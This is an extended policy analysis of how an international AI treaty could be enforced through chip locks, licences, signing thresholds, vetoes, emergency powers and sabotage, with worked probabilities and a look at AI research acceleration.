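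Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this fraud harder, but it also makes hostage-taking easier. With three approvers, the options are as follows.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusals that would lock every chip | States needed to keep the old rules running in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

Even under the middle option, two approvers could make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this if the two demanded better safety or a fairer share of AI's benefits. If extensions required five of nine approvers, either abuse would take five states. But if all nine also had to sign new rules, the most risk-tolerant of nine governments would set the level of safety instead of the most risk-tolerant of three.

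Aarne and Petrie suggest two further protections against double signing. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, although a government might move some chips to a secret data centre and claim they had gone missing in transit. Alternatively, each approver's private key could be kept inside a sealed processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and cannot produce two conflicting updates. They leave the details of this second option for further research.

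Extensions do not help states that want stricter rules, such as a lower compute threshold. One approver could still block stricter rules, but it could no longer stop everything.

### What a chip may do when its permission runs out

A locked chip could keep running under the baseline rules, which permit small-scale computing and work that governments have already approved. Petrie and colleagues compare these rules to a bill of rights, because no later decision could take those uses away. They point out that most chips that only run finished models might never need a licence. Developers would apply for one when they wanted to train a new model.

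With a good baseline, states might not need extensions, since an expired update would no longer be a disaster. They might also be more willing to accept majority voting on new rules, because a country that disliked the result could keep its essential services running on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major state, which still could not do frontier research while it held out.

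The baseline's permanence makes it a protection but also a risk. Governments could not force owners to install a corrected version, so a loophole might last as long as the chips do. A model that seemed safe when states approved it might turn out to be dangerous once they could no longer withdraw approval. The treaty would also have to decide who can approve work for the baseline, because a state that could approve its own work might escape the common rules.

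A generous baseline also weakens deterrence, because a defector that loses its licences can still run most of its economy on approved models. Based on the earlier figures, the authority would have to catch and stop defectors more often to compensate.

Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become looser. Designers could do this by making updates optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. No approver could then stop the chips by staying silent. If loosening the rules still required every approver's signature, the most cautious state would set the level of safety instead of the most risk-tolerant one.

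Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit the aftermath of a serious AI accident, when governments agree that the danger is real but not on how large it is. The first rules could forbid all computing above a moderate threshold, and later updates could add exceptions. The new chips would first go into data centres that run approved models, and research would move onto them after a pause. Under a ratchet, states could not tighten the rules if algorithms made smaller computations dangerous, and could not force owners to fix security flaws.

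Expiry can also release a chip from restrictions instead of stopping it. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which owners lock their own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot undo the lock early. Two rivals could make matching commitments and renew them well before they expire. If one did not renew, the other would have some warning before the first rival's chips were released. No outside body could switch the chips off, but the restraint would last only as long as both rivals kept renewing it.

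### Licences for particular chips

Common rules apply to every chip, so they are a poor way to punish one state. The authority would instead need to issue operating licences to particular devices, which it could then decline to renew. If a government said it had lost some chips, the other states could also agree never to license them again. That would reassure everyone if the chips were really lost, and it would disable any the government had kept.

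In the design described earlier, a licence from any one government keeps a chip running. Petrie and colleagues also mention requiring signatures from all the governments or a majority of them. The table assumes nine key-holders.

| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Failure the design makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 9 | 9 | A defector's chips keep running |
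| Any 5 of 9 | 5 | Either, depending on the alliances |
| All 9 | 1 | A compliant state's chips stop |

If any one signature is enough, the authority cannot restrain a key-holder, because that state can license its own chips. The treaty could bar states from doing so, but if each of the other eight governments had a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly renewing a defector's licence, there would still be a 57 per cent chance that at least one did. A friendly government might also issue the licence secretly, and Petrie and colleagues say it is technically hard to prove that nobody has issued one.

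When all nine governments must sign, the danger is that chips will stop by accident. Suppose each government meets 99 per cent of its deadlines, independently of the others. If licences last three months, a compliant state's chips have about a 30 per cent chance of stopping at least once a year. With weekly licences, the chance is about 99 per cent. A 5-of-9 rule would make accidental stoppages extremely rare, because five governments would have to miss the same deadline.

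Requiring all nine signatures also changes what a veto does. In the UN and European Union examples, an accused state or its ally used a veto to prevent a penalty. Here, any key-holder can stop another state's chips by refusing to sign its licence renewal. A defector's veto cannot prevent this, so it is protected only if it has found a way to unlock its chips. It can still retaliate by refusing to renew everyone else's licences.

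If members disabled the authority by cancelling its signing keys, every chip would stop when its current licence ran out. A defector would gain nothing from this, but compliant states might tolerate a captured authority rather than lose the use of their chips. The treaty could let each government license its own chips once the authority had closed. That would make it easier to shut down an abusive authority, but it would again give defectors a reason to shut down a sound one.

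### A veto that everyone holds

Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could use this mutual power deliberately. If each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing, a country falling behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They do not expect states to use the veto regularly. They compare the arrangement to a less explosive form of mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal in which states deter each other's bids for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage them.

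The veto might also be desirable in itself, given their earlier argument that AI development should perhaps require every major party's consent. On this view, it is good that one approver can halt research.

The idea is more plausible if the veto does not threaten hospitals and banks that use finished models. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest separating research chips, which would need everyone's permission, from deployment chips, which would follow the baseline rules. A dispute could then stop the training of new models without interrupting existing services.

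The distinction between research chips and deployment chips may be hard to maintain. Aarne and Petrie observe that AI systems already speed up the search for better algorithms, and that a state with more computing power can run more of these systems. A country with many deployment chips could therefore keep improving its algorithms while research chips everywhere stood idle. It might then use its veto to protect its lead, regardless of how dangerous further research would be.

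### How ready the hardware is

Nobody could build this system from the chips in use today. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Inspections and export controls are rated as deployable. Built-in off-switches are rated as still needing research and development, meaning on this scale that they are plausible but have no working prototype.

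Ansari ranks shared control lower, in the bottom category. These schemes require several parties to sign before a training run can start. Nobody has built a prototype or decided who should sign, how to manage the keys, or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. That last question, the default rule, is both one of the main political choices and an unsolved engineering problem.

Parts of such a system already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences that unlock extra functions on a chip they already have. Ansari describes a related proposal by the research organisation RAND, in which an AI chip without a current licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that chips can check a licence offline and receive the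 next one by physical delivery. However, a commercial lock only has to cost more to break than the licence is worth, while a government might spend billions to break a lock that held back its AI programme.

Ansari also compares the two lock designs. Petrie's security blocks are spread across the chip, so no single failure unlocks it, but they have no sealed boundary around them. A separate processor in a tamper-proof case is easier to protect physically, but the whole lock depends on that one part. For treaties, Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, because perfect protection against a state is unrealistic. Inspectors would still have to visit the chips to check for signs of tampering.

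The timetable may be a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began at the end of 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Requiring such locks is possible only because chip-making is concentrated in a few firms, and that concentration may weaken in the meantime.

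Existing chips without locks will also keep working. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, chips without locks would provide half the total after ten months and under 4 per cent after four years. But the computing power of those chips would not shrink by much, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with it. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that monitoring equipment outside the chip might cover older hardware, but leave open whether this would work in every case.

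Stopping chips completely may be the wrong response to many violations. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a full kill switch too drastic because it also interrupts harmless work on the same system, and proposes slowing chips by degrees instead. States might agree more readily to a mild slowdown than to a shutdown. The paper finds that most proposals for hardware enforcement are still policy ideas that engineers could not yet build.

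### Switches that someone else controls

China's government has already objected to the possibility of a foreign off-switch. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that H20 chips sold in China could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for remote shutdown.

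Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors and that nobody could access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The summons still showed that even suspicion of a switch could endanger sales.

Nvidia then argued against kill switches in general. Its executive David Reber said they would create single points of failure that hostile actors could exploit, according to Sun (2025). The company called a switch built into the hardware "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Petrie's design partly answers the first objection, because a single fault would not unlock the chip, but someone who obtained the signing keys could still do great damage. The second objection is correct, but an international authority would want that lack of user control.

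China was reacting to a switch that it thought the United States might control alone. It might view the switch differently if it shared control. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to let any single authority disable their chips remotely, and therefore rates such schemes as politically speculative. Shared control might overcome that objection, but no government has had to respond to a detailed offer of it.

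China would also need to trust the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design that experts from every bloc could examine, with a justification for each design choice. If the blocs could not work together, a chip could contain two checking processors, one made by each side, and lock whenever their outputs disagreed. A back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. But either side could probably stop the chip by making its own processor disagree, so this might give each side another veto.

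American lawmakers have concentrated on locating chips rather than switching them off. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as the possible methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible.

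On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act and two other bills had needed only his approval to join the annual defence bill. None of the three had become law by 4 December. According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. Neither measure would switch a chip off. Nvidia had already announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its processor-tracking software, which can support American government audits.

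A location check can become an off-switch if chips must pass it to function. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes this requirement for new chips, which would prove their location by exchanging messages with trusted servers and measuring the delay. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the servers could then disable a chip by not answering it. They suggest hiding each chip's identity from the servers and letting chips rely on servers in several countries, so that no single government could cut one off.

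China may not wait for a design it can trust. In August 2025, Sun reported a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that China would meet 55 per cent of its demand for AI chips by 2027. As China makes more of its own chips, other states will achieve less by putting locks on the chips they sell, unless China agrees to put the same locks on its own.

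## Who may act without a fresh vote

A lock inside a chip can stop a defector without a vote, but only if the defector's chips have locks. Otherwise somebody has to decide to act. A treaty can give that authority in advance to an official, a small group of states or any member with enough evidence. Key-holders could not then block an action by withholding consent, even if it was a mistake.

| Arrangement | Who can start an action | Who can stop it | Main danger |
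|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order by an official | The official | Any council member, after 30 days | A wrong limit for a month |
| Two-state council | Both states together | Either state | A council member escapes punishment |
| Switch-off by a minority | About 30% of members | Over 70%, if they all refuse to join in | An innocent state loses its chips |
| Sabotage by individual states | Any state with the means | Nobody | A mistaken attack leads to war |
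| Verification only | Any state, by ending its own restraint | Nobody | A false alarm restarts the race |

### An official with thirty days

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every cognitive task. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. A run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approved it in writing.

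The draft divides power between a technical body and an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The main exception is for emergencies. If delay would create a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the boundaries of banned research or the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring. The change lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it.

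This power would matter most after a sudden discovery. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a given amount of computing becomes about 9 per cent more productive in thirty days, so the council would have time to discuss a lower threshold. But a single discovery can have a much larger effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

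Eisenhower's pre-delegation also gave subordinates authority in advance, but a mistaken training limit would cost developers a month rather than start a war.

The safeguards on the Director-General have gaps. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue an expired change, which might make a temporary limit permanent. It also leaves unclear whether a council member could use its general veto to cancel a change before the thirty days were up. The council can recall the Director-General, but presumably this also requires consensus, so either member could protect an official who was acting in its interest. The other member could still refuse to extend the change.

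*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text from If Anyone Builds It, gives its Director-General the same thirty days but has a council of 15. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected members, and no member has a veto. If the council cannot agree within 24 hours whether to keep an emergency change, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to decide.

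The two texts also differ on what happens if the agency does not reply. Under the 15-member version, a training run between the two thresholds may go ahead after 30 days without a reply, although the agency can extend this deadline. An overworked inspectorate would therefore sometimes let training start by accident, whereas under the two-state version it would delay training.

### If a council member breaks the rules

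Emergency changes apply to everyone, so the Director-General could not use them to punish one state. The same steps would apply whether American intelligence found signs that China was secretly training a model above the threshold or China suspected the United States of doing so.

The United States would first notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer was unconvincing, the United States could ask for an inspection. The council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block it. Even if China agreed, it would have a say in choosing the inspectors. The council could also demand extra monitoring, make China give up chips or call for sanctions, but only after finding a violation, which China could also block. The articles on the council, inspections, disputes and protective actions do not require an accused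 member to recuse itself.

The draft models its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop them. But the draft leaves out this default. When there are two members, either can block an inspection. In the 15-member version, a majority can approve an inspection even if the accused state objects.

Once the council is deadlocked, the United States could act alone. The draft allows any member to take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly name its targets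 and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

The council reviews each protective action afterwards. But it would need consensus to find that the United States had acted wrongly, so the United States could block that finding just as China had blocked the first one. The veto protects a council member that cheats as well as one that attacks an innocent rival. Smaller members lack this protection, so if South Korea bombed a data centre by mistake, the United States and China could agree to punish it.

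Enforcement between the two strongest members would therefore rest on what each could do to the other. The draft would still be better than no agreement. Each of the two members would run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to pass all its information to both, so a veto could not hide the evidence. The deadlines are short in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before they attack. The notes acknowledge that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security, but argue that spelling out the rules makes deterrence clearer and misuse less likely.

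The promise not to retaliate is the least convincing part. A government that denies breaking the treaty would also deny that the attack met the treaty's requirements. A nuclear-armed state would be hard to persuade otherwise after missiles had hit its territory.

Enlarging the council would make matters worse, because each new member could also block inspections and penalties against itself. According to the draft, other powerful states might join.

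A member that wanted to escape the rules could also announce its withdrawal. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. If it refused, the others would again have to choose between accepting the breach and using force. The notes mention a less violent option, in which American and Chinese officials install kill switches in each other's clusters that could shut them down permanently. Using the switches would require no vote or military strike, but neither side could undo a mistaken or unauthorized shutdown.

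### Sabotage without an authority

If individual states would have to restrain the strongest defectors anyway, an authority might seem unnecessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, defends a version of this view. It describes mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage. A state would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and might eventually attack data centres or their power supplies. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead.

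No state could veto the response, so this arrangement does well on the "always" side when the project is visible. Its supporters can also argue that powerful states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. If so, agreeing in advance on the warning signs and the order of escalation could make an attack less likely to surprise anyone.

In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman started from similar assumptions and drew a more alarming conclusion. If superintelligence could make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, its rivals would have to attack before the project was finished, because afterwards they could no longer threaten anything. A rival might expect to keep the war limited with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake,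 did not know about the project or believed they could still win.

The disagreement is over whether governments would be deterred before anyone had to attack. Governments can learn little from nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas an AI project might become threatening over several months of better algorithms and larger training runs. A government could not easily tell its rival which step would provoke an attack, and the rival could always describe the project as commercial. The side falling behind would also have a reason to act early, while sabotage could still work.

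The delay from sabotage may also be shorter than its planners hope. Copies of a model's weights can survive the destruction of the data centre where it was trained. A state that expects an attack can also spread its chips over many sites or put them underground, which would make its AI project harder to stop and to inspect.

An attack on a data centre could leave the attacker less certain about where the chips and weights had gone. After the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors lost track of the country's enriched uranium. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft cites those strikes as a precedent, along with Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Under the draft, the coalition can end a protective action by certifying that the dangerous work has stopped, but someone would need access to the site to confirm this.

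### One mistaken government is enough

If many states can act alone, a mistaken attack requires only one of them to misjudge the evidence. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone has good intentions. When each member of a group can take a step that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Here, that member would be the government most convinced that an attack is justified.

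Suppose nine states each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack a compliant data centre. If only one state can act, the risk of an attack is 5 per cent. If all nine can act alone and judge independently, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent.

Now suppose the site is violating the treaty and each of the nine states has a 50 per cent chance of being both convinced and willing to act. The table shows what happens if the treaty requires more than one of them to agree.

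| States that must agree | Attack on an innocent site | Attack on a guilty site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 7% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 91% |

Requiring a second state removes about four fifths of the mistaken attacks and barely protects the guilty site. A third state makes mistaken attacks very rare, and the guilty site still escapes only 9 per cent of the time. This suggests the draft agreement should not let one member use force on its own evidence if another member could check it first.

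The improvement depends on having many states able to act. Suppose that only two have the necessary weapons and intelligence. If either may attack alone, a guilty site is hit 75 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 10 per cent. If both must agree, these figures fall to 25 per cent and 0.25 per cent. The situation would be similar if the United States or China were the suspect, because few other states could stop either of them. Requiring a second signature would then prevent many more justified attacks than it would if many states could act, and it would protect innocent sites less if both states relied on the same intelligence.

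Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. Applied to AI enforcement, it implies that a government about to attack should first share its evidence and take seriously that others with the same evidence had held back. But their model assumes that everyone wants what is best for all. Other governments might hold back because they trade with the suspected defector or would rather let someone else take the risk. Their inaction would then be weaker evidence of its innocence.

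The same arithmetic counts against a single-state veto. If each of nine states has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a justified penalty, and one refusal is enough, the penalty fails 37 per cent of the time. Whether every state can act alone or every state has a veto, the government that makes the largest mistake decides the outcome. That mistake could lead to an attack on an innocent site if states can act alone, or leave a guilty site unpunished if they have vetoes.

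### A switch for a minority of states

A compromise would let a minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, switch off a suspicious project's chips. In the nine-state example, that means three states. Two allies could not protect a defector, because only three of the other six states would need to vote for a shutdown. On the earlier assumptions, those six would stop the defector almost every time.

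An innocent state would be much less safe under a 3-of-9 rule than under a 5-of-9 rule. If each of the nine states wrongly approves a switch-off 20 per cent of the time, at least three will do so in about 26 per cent of cases, and at least five in 2 per cent. Friendly governments could not block a switch-off, because seven states would have to refuse.

A low threshold also lets the defector retaliate. The suspect and its two allies make three states, which is enough to switch off everybody else. The treaty could bar a state from using the switch while it was under investigation, but that would not stop three friendly states from using it instead. If the switch also worked on data centres run by the authority itself, the same three could disable a sound authority.

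Time limits would reduce these dangers. Three states might be allowed to halt a project for 14 days, after which it could resume unless five states voted to extend the halt. An innocent state would still face a 26 per cent chance of a short interruption, but only a 2 per cent chance of a longer one. A defector shielded by three states would almost certainly be stopped for two weeks, and the halt would continue 89 per cent of the time. The treaty would also have to prevent the same three states from ordering one halt after another.

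This works because a two-week halt is tolerable and a vote can follow it. A later vote can't reverse an air strike, so the rule for starting one has to be as strict as the rule for continuing a halt past two weeks.

Some versions of this idea would also leave well-armed states free to destroy data centres on their own if the collective switch failed or the authority fell into the wrong hands. Building the data centres far from cities would reduce casualties. In effect, each of those states would have its own veto over the authority, enforced by missiles instead of a treaty. This veto would strongly protect against capture of the authority, but a well-armed defector would also have it, while a small country whose chips the authority had wrongly shut off would not.

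### Verification with no common enforcer

An agreement could have members only verify each other's conduct, without giving anyone new powers to attack or switch off chips. If one member broke the rules, the others could stop complying as well. Aarne and Petrie prefer this to enforcing the rules through locks in everyone's chips, mainly because the compliant states could respond at once. They add that a common lock might have a software flaw, and a state that found it could unlock a very large number of chips quickly, whereas physical tampering would be slow and easier to notice.

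No veto could delay this response, since a state needs no permission to end its own restraint. But the agreement could collapse suddenly. All the members would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for dangerous training methods the agreement had forbidden. Locked chips would slow that race, and a state that wanted to leave openly would first have to build new chips.

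Aarne and Petrie note that a more dangerous collapse could make the agreement more stable, because cheating would be less attractive. In an example from their model, a state complies as long as its chance of winning by cheating is below 74 per cent. If a sudden collapse raised the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent, that limit would rise to 83 per cent.

The same change makes a false alarm more harmful. As with nuclear weapons, a threat that deters better does more damage if someone carries it out by mistake. Suppose that each year members have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly believing someone has cheated and abandoning the agreement. Over ten years, the chance is about 40 per cent. The resulting risk of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent if a race is as dangerous as Aarne and Petrie assume, and 8 per cent if a sudden collapse doubles the danger.

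In practice, states would have milder options than ending the agreement. Aarne and Petrie's model treats every breach as total, but they point out that real cases would range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre. A state that had committed a small violation could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to win back trust. Trust would be difficult to win back after the discovery of a secret data centre, because the other members would wonder how many more there were.

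Verification must also distinguish forbidden work from ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it was by late 2026, when leading companies were using the same families of models to serve customers and to speed up their own research. A data centre full of busy chips might be doing either.

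### How quickly a breach could become decisive

Retaliation deters cheating only if it comes in time. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie doubted that a few hours of cheating could be decisive. They considered hours because they assumed that monitoring would be close to real time.

AI research has sped up since then. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at the American company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a reasonable range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

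Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by bringing their forecasts forward. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's tests of public models support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

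A doubled pace of research is still far too slow for a decisive breach within hours. At twice the old rate, ten hours of secret research produce what used to take twenty. Research would have to run almost 900 times as fast to produce a year's worth of the old progress in ten hours. Models also remain weaker at some of the work such a leap would require. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

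Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will soon automate AI research but considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would hold research back, but one could still come later. An enforcement authority will slow a defector's research by cutting off its chips if researchers keep needing more computing power for their experiments. The authority will have much less influence if it controls only new chips and AI systems can make rapid progress on those the defector already has.

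A breach could also become decisive without new research. A state might already have a dangerous model that the agreement forbids it to use. Copying the weights or launching a cyberattack with the model could take hours, however long the training took. Such a breach becomes more plausible each year as models improve. Aarne and Petrie's judgement therefore still looks right for a breach that starts with new research, but it is less certain for one that starts with a finished model.

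A delay of weeks in responding to slower breaches does more harm at the new pace. A thirty-day wait now allows as much progress as about two months did at the old rate, or three months at the upper end of METR's range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated in its 2025 draft that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If Chinese research has sped up as much as Anthropic's, catching up would now take about three months, and a thirty-day wait would use up a third of that time.

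The draft allows five days for answering a complaint, which would still be acceptable for most breaches. But it sets no deadline for the council to decide whether a violation has taken place. A defector on the council would not need its veto if it could keep the discussion going for two months.

Governments would also have to judge their rivals' pace on poor evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company, yet much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government assessing a foreign laboratory would usually see less than METR did.

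Time pressure therefore makes it more tempting to let states act alone and makes their mistakes more likely. If a fear of falling behind doubled each state's chance of wrongly attacking an innocent site from 5 to 10 per cent, the risk of a wrongful attack would rise from 37 to 61 per cent if any one of nine states could act alone, and from 7 to 23 per cent if two had to agree. A treaty could respond by letting a few states order a short halt within hours while requiring wider agreement for an attack. That would help only if the halt worked on the defector's chips.
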